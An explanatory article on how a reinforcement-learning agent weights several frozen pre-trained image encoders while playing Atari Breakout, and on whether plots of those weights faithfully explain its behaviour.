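# Explaining which pre-trained representation a reinforcement-learning agent relies on during an episode

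## What does it mean for an agent to rely on a representation?

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When its input is an image, the agent has to reduce tens of thousands of pixel values to a more compact form, called a representation, before it can choose an action. Most agents that work from images learn a single representation. A few use several, each from a separate neural network trained beforehand, and learn how much of each to mix in at every moment.

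The mixing proportions are easy to record and plot. *Combining Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Piccoli, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such an agent around a method called Weight Sharing Attention (WSA) and presents the plot as an explanation of the agent's behaviour: with the game frames and the proportions side by side, "one can appreciate the agents' decision-making process". Whether the plot does explain the behaviour depends on what "relying on" a representation means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

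### Breakout as a learning problem

Breakout, an early Atari console game, contains all the parts of the problem. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, the reference page for a version researchers use, each brick's points depend on its colour, and the player has five lives and four actions: do nothing, fire (which launches the ball), move right and move left.

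At each step the agent receives an observation, here the colour picture on the screen, which is 210 by 160 pixels. One picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed their network the last four frames together. WSA agents do the same. Mnih and colleagues also defined the reward as the change in the game score, so in Breakout it is zero on most steps and positive when a brick breaks. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. An episode is one game, from the first ball to the loss of the last life.

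Reward alone is a poor guide to a good move, because the paddle movement that saves the ball comes well before the brick that the ball then breaks. Many agents therefore also learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the quantity behind it as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

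G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the average G the policy would obtain from there. With γ at 0.99, a point fifteen steps away is worth 0.86 of a point now. A situation can have a high value even while the score isn't changing. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe an agent from their company, DeepMind, that learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

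During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers inside its networks, to make actions that led to reward more likely. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the customary reference scores for judging play in Breakout as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a professional human player. Well-trained agents reach several hundred.

### Encoders, and why an agent might have several

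A person who tries Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out. An untrained network has only pixels and a score, from which it must learn both to pick out the ball and to respond to it. Picking out the ball is the job of the encoder, a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers. Agents are usually trained end to end, which means the encoder starts from random parameters and learns together with the policy, from the same rewards.

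The alternative is to bring in an encoder from elsewhere and freeze it, so that its parameters stay fixed while the rest of the agent learns. WSA's encoders are pre-trained and frozen. A small trained layer, the adapter, resizes the encoder's output, and the resized list of numbers is the embedding. A frozen encoder can also be untrained, like the one in the Atari agents of *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), which keeps its random starting parameters and turns each screen into 3,136 numbers.

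*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot arms in simulation, gives the practical case for freezing the encoder. Learning to see and learning to act are each hard, and end-to-end training couples them. With the encoder frozen, the learning algorithm doesn't have to compute updates for the encoder's parameters, and it can compute each image's embedding once and reuse it on later passes over the same data. Freezing also preserves what the encoder learned from natural photographs, which further training on simulated images could degrade. The drawback is that features learned for another purpose may not suit the reward, a limitation that *SegDAC* (2025) acknowledges for its own frozen image model.

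It is hard to know in advance which encoder will work best. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) trained the same kind of navigation agent in simulated houses with each of three frozen encoders. In the house where it had trained, the agent found its target in 90 to 92 per cent of attempts with every encoder. Changing the wall and floor surfaces, the lighting and the sky reduced success to 72 per cent with one encoder, 47 with another and 35 with the third. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) ranks frozen encoders on two robot-manipulation benchmarks, and the two rankings agree only moderately (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order on both). A designer can instead supply several encoders and let the agent learn how to use them. *VER* (2025) does this for robots, with a learned mechanism that selects from a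 library of visual experts.

Piccoli and colleagues gave their Breakout agent four frozen encoders: one that marks moving objects, two from a model that finds key points on objects, and one that summarises the state of the game. Their evaluation scores, rounded, give some idea of how useful this combination is.

| Breakout agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| End-to-end training | 404 |
| WSA, encoders pre-trained on random and expert play | 346 |
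| WSA, encoders pre-trained on random play only | 100 |
| Plain average of the embeddings, no learned weights | 62 |
| Encoders not pre-trained, learning alongside the policy | 9 |
| One large general-purpose image encoder | 8 |

Pre-training clearly helped, and so did learning how to mix the representations. Piccoli and colleagues attribute the first WSA agent's low score to pre-training on frames from random play. Random play rarely clears much of the wall, so the encoders were not trained on the late game. Pre-training on frames from expert play closed most of the gap.

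The bottom row can't separate the effect of the number of encoders from the effect of their kind, because the large encoder learned from ordinary images and the four smaller ones learned from the game itself. General-purpose encoders also don't always fail on Atari. In a preliminary test on a Space Invaders task in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with one frozen general-purpose encoder ended up performing about as well as an agent that trained its own.

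Across nine games, with tuned training settings, WSA had the higher average score in five and end-to-end training in four, which is roughly a draw. The wider literature does not settle the matter either. *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that reuse trained models and found only one that tested an ensemble of models. It also found that researchers rarely match computing budgets between the methods they compare. The case for using several frozen encoders therefore depends partly on other advantages, including explainability, which Piccoli and colleagues name.

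### Three meanings of "relies on"

One measure of how much the agent relies on each of its four encoders is the encoder weight, the number by which the agent multiplies an encoder's embedding at a given time step before adding the embeddings together. The agent computes this weight anew at every step, unlike the network parameters that are also called weights. Another measure is the contribution, which is what the multiplied embedding adds to the combined representation or to the score that the policy then assigns to an action. An encoder with a large weight still contributes very little if the numbers in its embedding are near zero.

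Causal reliance is how much removing or disturbing the representation changes the agent's actions or score. Removing a part or blanking it out to see what changes is called an ablation. Anyone with access to the network can calculate weights and contributions from an ordinary game, but measuring causal reliance requires an experiment.

The three can differ even in ordinary decisions. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. They consult three sources, rate each one's outlook from −10 (certainly dry) to +10 (certainly wet), multiply each rating by how much they trust the source, and take the umbrella if the sum is above zero.

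| Source | Weight | Monday: rating | Monday: contribution | Tuesday: rating | Tuesday: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National forecast | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Local forecast | 0.3 | +8 | +2.4 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Neighbour | 0.1 | +5 | +0.5 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | | +3.5 | | +0.2 |

On Monday the national forecast has the largest weight and the local forecast makes the largest contribution, but neither is necessary, because the sum stays positive when any one source is removed. On Tuesday the national forecast has both the largest weight and the largest contribution, but the sum without it is +0.8, so the person still takes an umbrella. Removing either of the minor sources does change the decision. The sum is −0.3 without the neighbour and −0.1 without the local forecast, so in both cases the person goes out without an umbrella.

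An agent's network does more with the combined representation than check whether a sum is positive. It was trained with all the embeddings present, so removing one may disrupt it just because the input is unfamiliar. The effects of a changed action can also build up. In Breakout, moving the paddle differently can send the ball back at another angle, which changes the rest of the game. But if the ball is far up the screen and the paddle has time to get back, the changed action may not affect the score. Causal reliance can therefore differ between single actions and the final score, so anyone who reports a figure has to say which they measured.

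*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines model reliance for prediction models as the expected error with one input scrambled, divided by the expected error with that input intact. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and 1 means that it makes no difference. Values below 1 are possible, but the models that produce them are usually not the best available. A game has no prediction error, but the loss of points can serve much the same purpose.

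### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend with a convincing but wrong explanation, when an obviously bad explanation would have been better for the judge.

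Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval of an explanation does not show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can also be perfectly faithful when the model gets something wrong.

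The agent computes encoder weights and multiplies by them, so a weight of 0.7 is an exact record of that multiplication. Explaining the agent's behaviour requires a further claim, such as "the agent is using the object-tracking encoder to follow the ball", which can be false even when the weight is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a model because its designers call it "inherently interpretable", a claim they think still needs checking. One of their examples is attention, a mechanism in text models that also produces weights and whose faithfulness was disputed at the time.

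Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful in every case, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model, and on which inputs. For example, a plot of a Breakout agent's weights could be a good guide early in the game and a poor one once most of the bricks are gone.

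### Change within a game and change over training

The weights an agent assigns to its encoders vary on two time scales. When a trained agent plays a game, all parameters are fixed, so the weights change only because the frames change. During training, the learning algorithm also changes the parameters, at what Murphy calls "a slower time scale", so the same frame can receive different weights early and late in training. The embeddings change during training too, because the encoders are frozen but their adapters are not.

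Piccoli and colleagues publish a plot of each kind. The first follows the weights through play in Breakout, with sample frames. The second is a bar chart of average weights at successive stages of training, as the researchers add or remove encoders. Only the first bears on which representation an agent uses at a given moment of a game. The averages don't show timing, because an encoder with a weight of 0.9 for the first half of every game and 0.1 for the second half has the same average as one that stays at 0.5 throughout.

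Comparing an encoder's average weight across stages of training can also mislead because, as Mnih and colleagues observed, an agent's data change as its behaviour changes. In Breakout, a better player sees more frames with few bricks left. If an encoder tends to receive more weight in those frames, its average will rise as the agent improves, even if the agent would weight any given frame exactly as before. Running the same saved frames through an early and a late copy of the agent would show whether the weighting itself had changed.

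## How does the agent compute a weight for each frozen encoder?

For each frame, every frozen encoder in a trained WSA agent processes the recent frames, and an adapter resizes the result into an embedding. A small network scores each embedding, and the agent divides the scores by their total to get the weights. It then multiplies each embedding by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum to the policy. WSA dates from a 2024 master's thesis at the University of Pisa, *Adaptively combining skill embeddings for Reinforcement Learning agents*, which Davide Bacciu and Elia Piccoli supervised. Piccoli and colleagues published the full study in the proceedings of a conference on lifelong learning agents in 2026.

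### What the encoders learned beforehand

For each game, Piccoli and colleagues recorded a million frames of random play and trained the encoders on them. None of the training tasks involves the game score, so pre-training does not link an encoder's output to good play.

The state-representation encoder learns to distinguish the frame that follows a given frame from frames taken at other moments, using small patches of the screen as well as the whole picture. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. The positions of the ball and paddle help with this task, but a static background doesn't because it looks the same at every moment.

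Anand and colleagues tested what the encoder had captured by freezing it and training linear classifiers to predict facts about the game from its output, using labels from the console's memory. For Breakout, the labels cover the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates and 32 other variables, such as whether a particular brick is still there. On frames from random play, the classifiers had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for an untrained encoder and 0.94 for one trained on the correct answers. But the researchers dropped variables that hardly varied in the recorded play, which in Breakout probably included the bricks that random play seldom reaches, so the 0.88 is weak evidence of what the encoder captures late in the game.

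The video object segmentation encoder marks whatever moves. *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goel, Weng and Poupart, 2018) describes a network that takes two consecutive frames and produces 20 masks, each marking the pixels of one possible object, and an estimate of how far each object shifted. The network uses the masks and shifts to rebuild the earlier frame from the later one, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one. In Breakout, the network split the paddle into a left and a right part and treated the middle as stationary, because the paddle is one flat colour and a small movement changes only the pixels at its ends.

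Goel and colleagues note that this network is not designed to capture static objects, and they paired it with a second network that could. The bricks in Breakout are static, so a WSA agent has to get its information about them mainly from the other encoders.

Both keypoint encoders come from a model by Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) that finds key points on objects. One is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters and produces 128 maps of local visual features, each 21 cells by 21. The other, KeyNet, predicts where the key points are and produces four maps of the same size. Piccoli and colleagues set the number of key points to four, so each map presumably corresponds to one key point.

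### From embeddings to weights

The encoders' outputs range from 512 numbers for the state representation to 141,120 for the 20 masks. Adapters convert them all to a common length, 256 numbers for the Breakout agent and 1,024 for the Pong agent. Piccoli and colleagues describe each adapter as one linear layer, which takes weighted sums of its inputs, followed by a non-linearity, a simple fixed function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

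A linear layer from 141,120 numbers to 256 has about 36 million parameters, but Piccoli and colleagues count only 8.7 million trainable parameters in their smallest WSA configuration, so this description must be incomplete. The code probably shrinks the larger maps first. The adapters are trained along with the policy, so an embedding holds whatever part of the encoder's output proved useful for the game.

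The context comes from a fifth frozen network, an autoencoder, which has its own adapter. An autoencoder learns to compress a picture and rebuild it from the compressed version, so its encoding describes the screen as a whole. The context helps set the weights but is not one of the embeddings in the sum, so the autoencoder can affect the agent's action only through the four weights.

With C for the context, Eᵢ for the embedding of encoder i and f for the small scoring network, the calculation is:

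sᵢ = f(C, Eᵢ)

wᵢ = sᵢ / (|s₁| + |s₂| + |s₃| + |s₄|)

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + w₄E₄

Here sᵢ is the raw score, wᵢ is the encoder weight, and R is the combined representation. The divisor is the L1 norm of the scores, which is the sum of their absolute values.

The "weight sharing" in the method's name means that f scores all four encoders with the same parameters. It can therefore favour the segmentation encoder, for example, only based on the values in that encoder's embedding. Sharing also allows the number of encoders to change, and Piccoli and colleagues used this to add and remove encoders during training.

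How the context can affect the weights depends on the depth of f. With no hidden layer, a score would be a weighted sum of the numbers in C plus a weighted sum of the numbers in Eᵢ, so the context would add the same amount to all four scores. This could make the weights more or less equal, but as long as the scores stayed positive, it could never change which encoder came first. A hidden layer removes this restriction. Piccoli and colleagues call the Atari version "single layer", but they also describe a version with three hidden layers as the Atari network plus two, which implies that the Atari network has one. In a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a cube, the agent with the shallow network failed to learn, while the agent with three hidden layers succeeded in about 90 per cent of 16 test episodes.

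Suppose that on one Breakout frame the raw scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Dividing each by their sum, 3.0, gives weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The embeddings below have two numbers each instead of 256 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Encoder | Raw score | Weight | Embedding | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | 0.9 | 0.30 | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.0) |
| Keypoint features | 0.3 | 0.10 | (0, 2) | (0.0, 0.2) |
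| KeyNet | 0.6 | 0.20 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Video object segmentation | 1.2 | 0.40 | (2, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.00 | | (1.3, 0.8) |

The policy receives only the pair (1.3, 0.8). It does not receive the separate embeddings or the weights.

An encoder's weight depends on the other encoders' scores as well as its own. If the segmentation score fell from 1.2 to 0.6, the weight of the state representation would rise from 0.30 to 0.375 even if its own score stayed the same. A rising line in a plot of weights can therefore mean that the other encoders' scores have dropped. Every encoder runs at every step, even when its weight is low, and together with the autoencoder they take about 3.4 of the 3.9 milliseconds that the agent needs to encode an observation.

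The weights can be read as shares, with 40 per cent of the mixture coming from the segmentation encoder, only if no score can be negative. With a second score of −0.3, the L1 norm is still 3.0, but the weights become 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, which sum to 0.8. The agent would then be subtracting a tenth of the keypoint features from the mixture, and the segmentation encoder's weight of 0.40 would no longer represent 40 per cent of the total.

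Piccoli and colleagues state that the division makes the weights non-negative and turns them into a probability distribution. However, dividing by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign, and their printed algorithm has no other step that would prevent negative scores. The weights would be non-negative if f ended in an operation that never outputs a negative number, which readers could check in a line or so of the released code. The weights can be read as shares only if none are negative.

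### What training rewards

The scoring network learns only from the reinforcement-learning objective, without labels showing which encoder the agent should use for each frame. Most of the Atari agents are trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The PPO objective here combines a term for improving the agent's actions, a term for making its value estimate more accurate (with a coefficient of 0.5) and a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied (0.01).

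Call the objective J, and let g be its gradient with respect to R. This is a list of numbers that gives, for each number in the combined representation, how much J would improve if that number rose slightly. Suppose also that the scores are non-negative and sum to S, so that R = (s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + s₃E₃ + s₄E₄)/S. Raising one score sᵢ has two effects on R. It adds more of Eᵢ to the sum in brackets, and it increases S, which dilutes all the embeddings. By the quotient rule the net change in R is (Eᵢ − R)/S for each unit of sᵢ, and so

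∂J/∂sᵢ = g·(Eᵢ − R)/S

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. In words, training pushes an encoder's score up when moving the current mixture towards that encoder's embedding would improve the objective, and pushes it down when the same move would make the objective worse. The push is stronger when the embedding differs more from the mixture in a direction that matters.

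In the example, R is (1.3, 0.8). Suppose g is (0, 1), so only an increase in the second number would help. The gradient is then (2 − 0.8)/3 = +0.40 for the keypoint features, (0 − 0.8)/3 = −0.27 for the state representation, and (1 − 0.8)/3 = +0.07 for each of the other two. The keypoint encoder has the lowest weight and the largest positive gradient. The segmentation encoder has the highest weight, but its gradient is close to zero because the second number in its embedding is close to that of the mixture.

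But the algorithm can change a score only by updating the parameters of f, which all the encoders share. Each update combines contributions from all four encoders over a batch of 256 time steps. An adjustment that raises the keypoint score on one frame will also change other scores on other frames.

The formula compares an embedding with the current mixture, so a score reflects how useful an encoder is given what the others already supply. An encoder can carry the ball's exact position and still gain no weight from training if the mixture already contains that information. When moving the mixture towards any of the four embeddings would not change the objective, every gradient is zero and the reward provides no basis for any particular division of weight, but the agent still computes weights and a plot still shows them.

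If the policy and the value estimate are both computed from R, as is usual in agents of this type, g contains a part for each. An encoder may therefore have a high weight because it helps predict how many points are still to come, even on frames where it doesn't help determine which way to move the paddle.

The adapters learn alongside the scores. Through the sum that forms R, each adapter receives a training signal equal to g multiplied by its encoder's weight, so in the example the segmentation adapter's signal is four times as large as the keypoint adapter's. An encoder that starts with a high weight by chance could keep its lead partly because its adapter improves faster, although optimisers that rescale each parameter's updates would reduce this effect. Comparing the weights of agents trained from different random starting points would show whether this happens.

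### Other ways to merge the embeddings

Piccoli and colleagues also tried six other combination modules and a plain average. Most of them don't produce a weight for each encoder. The simplest joins the encoders' outputs into one long list, and a variant resizes them first. The next layer has separate parameters for every number in the list, so an encoder's influence is spread over thousands of parameters. One could still calculate what each encoder adds to that layer, but the agent doesn't produce a single weight per encoder as it plays. The same is true of the convolutional module, which stacks image-shaped outputs and filters them together, a module that mixes these approaches, and a module built from reservoir layers, whose internal connections are random and fixed.

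A plain average has a readable weight for each encoder, but it is always 0.25. Only dot-product attention, the mechanism common in text models, gives each encoder a weight that changes from frame to frame as WSA's does. It scores an encoder by multiplying a list of numbers derived from the context, entry by entry, with a matching list derived from the embedding and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 would become weights of 0.27, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.37. If the second score were −0.3, the weights would be 0.29, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.40. Softmax guarantees that the weights are positive and, apart from rounding, sum to one, which WSA's printed algorithm does not guarantee.

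Piccoli and colleagues left dot-product attention out of their main comparison because it did not rank among the top three modules in any of the three games they used for initial selection. They also do not compare its weights with WSA's. If both modules shifted weight between the same encoders at the same points in a game, the pattern would more likely reflect the game than a peculiarity of one module.

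### How well the agents play

The main comparison used the algorithm's default settings and 10 million training steps. Each score is an average over five test seeds.

| Agent | Pong | Ms. Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of embeddings | 20.38 | 642.87 | 62.30 |
| Best other module tested | 21.00 | 1,801.30 | 87.17 |
| WSA | 21.00 | 2,530.20 | 99.58 |
| End-to-end training | 20.51 | 2,145.80 | 404.46 |

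The plain average almost reaches Pong's maximum score of 21. Learned weights barely improve the score in that game, so a plot of them could not explain much about why the agent wins. In Ms. Pacman, WSA scores about four times as much as the plain average.

That gap is decent evidence that changing the weights from frame to frame helps. Since the adapters can enlarge or shrink their embeddings, an agent that averages could in principle learn any fixed mixture of the four encoders, but it can't change the mixture to suit the frame. It may also be harder to train, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. There is also some doubt about whether the baseline averages the embeddings, because an appendix to the paper describes it as a concatenation.

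Piccoli and colleagues took the end-to-end scores from the Open RL Benchmark, a public collection of training runs, rather than training those agents themselves. With a different learning algorithm, DQN, they report that WSA scored higher than end-to-end training in Breakout (213 to 167) and Ms. Pacman (2,047 to 1,701), and about the same in Pong and Space Invaders.

For the comparison across nine games they tuned WSA's settings separately for each game.

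| Game | WSA, tuned | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,131 | 1,511 |
| Beam Rider | 1,444 | 2,843 |
| Breakout | 396 | 404 |
| Enduro | 1,113 | 1,062 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,503 | 2,146 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Qbert | 9,195 | 15,298 |
| Seaquest | 2,795 | 1,518 |
| Space Invaders | 834 | 1,039 |

In Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the difference between WSA and end-to-end training is small compared with the variation between runs. Each method clearly outperforms the other in three of the remaining games. WSA averages 0.53 and end-to-end training 0.57 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, with each game capped at 1.

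The comparison probably favors WSA somewhat. WSA was tuned over 50 to 100 trial runs per game, with training length as one of the tuned settings (up to 25 million steps), while the end-to-end scores are the same benchmark figures as before. However, WSA was at a disadvantage on Beam Rider and Enduro, where its agents lacked the state-representation encoder because Anand and colleagues had not labelled the memory of those games.

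### Retraining the encoders for Breakout

WSA scored 99.58 in Breakout with encoders trained only on random play. Piccoli and colleagues first enlarged the network that turns R into actions from one layer to three, which raised the score to 156.17. They then retrained every encoder on new frames from both random and expert play and trained a new agent on them, which raised the score to 345.52.

Two of the other modules went through the same procedure. The one that resizes and concatenates the outputs improved from 87 to 199, while the convolutional one fell from 66 to 62. How much an agent gained from better encoders therefore depended on how it combined them. The repair also has a practical drawback, since someone has to supply expert play for the encoders to learn from.

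Goel and colleagues described this weakness of random-play data in 2018 and addressed it by continuing to train the encoder on its original task while the agent learned. WSA freezes its encoders, so the scoring network can lower the weight of an encoder whose output has become unreliable but cannot correct the output. The weights are relative, so they would not necessarily show such a failure. As long as the scores are non-negative and not all zero, the weights sum to one, even on a frame that all four encoders represent badly.

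## How do the weights change as a game unfolds?

Piccoli and colleagues publish one plot of the encoder weights during play, for Breakout, with sample frames beside the curves. The video object segmentation encoder, which marks moving objects, has the highest weight throughout. While most of the bricks are standing, the state-representation and keypoint encoders also have some weight. Once the ball gets above the wall and starts to clear the bricks quickly, the segmentation encoder's weight gradually rises, and it dominates late in the game.

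Piccoli and colleagues write that the rise "may be attributed" to this encoder's pre-training on moving objects. They argue that late in the game the agent has to wait for the ball to hit the bricks and fall, so tracking objects over time becomes particularly important. They are more confident in the caption, where they write that WSA ends up "relying predominantly on a single model".

The plot's curves could come from one game or from an average of several, since the text refers to "an episode" and the caption to "rollouts", meaning recorded stretches of play. Piccoli and colleagues do not say how many games or training runs the plot covers, and they report no statistical test for it.

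They also don't say which of their Breakout agents the plot shows. A full wall is worth 448 points, according to *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), a study of a different Breakout agent. The first WSA agent averaged less than a quarter of that, so it can't often have cleared most of the wall. The plot more likely comes from the retrained agent or the tuned one, though the first agent could have had one good game.

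### Rival explanations

As a game of Breakout goes on, bricks disappear, the displayed score rises, and the ball begins to spend time above the wall. The agent computes its weights from the last four frames alone, so elapsed time can affect them only through something visible on the screen. Because these visible changes happen together, a plot of the weights over one game can't show which one the weights respond to.

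Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used the same game to show how easily such a coincidence can mislead. They studied saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In one frame, a Breakout agent's map was bright over the tunnel in the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had been responding to the tunnel, the bright patch should have moved with it at about the same strength. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. They concluded that higher saliency after a tunnel forms "does not generally imply causal dependence", and that location probably influenced both. Among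 46 published claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence, they found only three with further experimental support.

The tracking explanation also has a difficulty, because the paddle's movements matter least while the ball is above the wall, where, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, the agent cannot lose it. Early in the game, the ball keeps coming back and the agent has to follow it almost constantly. If the segmentation encoder gains weight because it helps the agent catch the ball, its weight should rise when the ball drops back towards the paddle and fall while the ball bounces above the wall. The opposite pattern would suggest a different role, perhaps in the value estimate. In the agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied, the value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion and peaked when it was finished. Piccoli and colleagues do not report separate weights for frames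 with the ball above and below the wall.

Unfamiliar screens could also explain the rise, even if the need to track stayed the same. Encoders pre-trained only on random play had hardly any late-game screens in their training data. The segmentation encoder responds to movement, so missing bricks may affect its output less than the other encoders' outputs. If the scoring network learned to give the other encoders lower scores on those screens, the segmentation encoder's share would rise.

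If this explanation is right, raw scores should fall for the other three encoders, and the rise should be smaller in agents whose encoders saw expert play. Piccoli and colleagues trained agents with and without such encoders, but they publish a plot for only one agent. If that agent's encoders had seen expert play, the explanation is somewhat weaker. Other games could also test it. The weights should drift this way in Space Invaders, where Piccoli and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch as aliens disappear and structures take damage, but not in Pong, where the screen stays much the same all game.

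The weight might also just follow the number of bricks left. The context summarises the whole screen, much of which is wall, so a scoring network that responded to the wall's appearance would shift the weights as bricks disappeared, wherever the ball was. A gradual rise fits this explanation quite well, because the wall empties brick by brick, whereas the ball can pass through a gap in a few frames. But the gradual rise is weak evidence if Piccoli and colleagues smoothed or averaged the curves, since either step would make sudden changes look gradual.

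Another possibility is that the segmentation embedding's magnitude shrinks late in the game. The larger weight might then only keep the encoder's contribution level, where contribution is the weight multiplied by that magnitude. Piccoli and colleagues do not report these magnitudes.

The preference for the segmentation encoder could also be an accident of one training run. Encoders with overlapping information can substitute for each other, so an agent with different starting parameters might have come to rely on the keypoint features. In a separate experiment, Piccoli and colleagues removed encoders one at a time during training, and they report that the convolutional keypoint encoder had the highest weight "at the end of the training". This is only a hint, because they removed the segmentation encoder first, so it may no longer have been available by then, and they do not name the game.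 For their score comparisons, they trained several agents per game from different seeds, and plotting each agent's weights would show whether the preference holds across runs.

### Summarising a trace so that it can test a claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim about an agent in three parts: what is salient, what representation the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. For WSA, the claim might be that the segmentation weight is high when the ball is falling, that the agent has learned to track the ball, and that the paddle therefore meets it. The first part is worth checking first, and requires only recorded weights and ball positions. Atrey and colleagues had the impression from watching Amidar, another Atari game, that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed at best a weak relationship, and moving the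 enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

An analyst needs a record of the game to compare with the weights. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states and extracted the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether the wall had a clear column. With labels like these, an analyst can align many games at the step when the ball first passes above the wall and average the segmentation weight at each step before and after it. If the ball's position matters, the average should jump at that step, and it should drop when the games are aligned at the ball's return instead. If only the brick count matters, the average should change gradually, without a jump.

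Averaging the weights across games aligned at their first frame would hide this difference. Suppose the weight jumps at step 400 in one game, step 600 in another and step 900 in a third. The average then rises in three smaller jumps, and with enough games it looks gradual even though the change was sudden in every one.

Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H = −(w₁ log₂ w₁ + w₂ log₂ w₂ + w₃ log₂ w₃ + w₄ log₂ w₄)

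The entropy of the four weights is 2 bits when each is 0.25 and zero when one encoder has all the weight. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.36 bits. If the agent specialises late in the game, entropy should be lower on late frames, and an analyst can test this without deciding in advance which encoder should dominate. The entropy formula works only if no weight is negative.

The analyst should also calculate entropy for each frame before averaging. If an agent alternates between putting all its weight on one encoder and all on another, the entropy of its weights is zero on every frame. But its average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so a smoothed plot would show a steady mixture that the agent never used. If the curves in the Breakout plot are averages, the early spread of weights could partly reflect this alternation.

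An analyst can separate the effect of elapsed time from that of the game situation by comparing frames that match on one and differ on the other. In a hypothetical example, the analyst takes 1,000 frames from the first half of many games and 1,000 from the second half, groups each set by the ball's position, and averages the segmentation weight in each group.

| Invented data | Ball below the wall | Ball above the wall | All frames |
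|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the game | 0.40 (900 frames) | 0.70 (100 frames) | 0.43 |
| Second half of the game | 0.35 (400 frames) | 0.65 (600 frames) | 0.53 |

The average weight rises from 0.43 to 0.53 over the game, but it falls by 0.05 among frames with the ball in the same place. The average rises only because the ball spends more of the second half above the wall, where the weight is higher. The agent has no clock, so the fall of 0.05 must come from something else on the screen, such as the bricks or the score. The analyst would therefore have to repeat the comparison among frames with similar numbers of bricks.

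Ordinary play includes some useful cases for studying how the weights change. Zahavy and colleagues found that their agent sometimes got stuck with a few bricks left, while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. The bricks and score don't change during this time, so any change in the weights must come from the ball and paddle. They also found that an emulator bug sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was complete, so it got above the wall earlier than usual.

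Correlating a whole weight trace with the brick count is riskier. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, a paper on how neuroscientists look for value signals in brain recordings, explains that two unrelated series that both change slowly have larger regression coefficients, on average, than series without that structure, so a test that ignores the slow change produces too many false positives. The brick count changes slowly, and so does any weight that drifts over a game. Consecutive inputs to a WSA agent also share three of their four frames, so 10,000 time steps provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent observations would.

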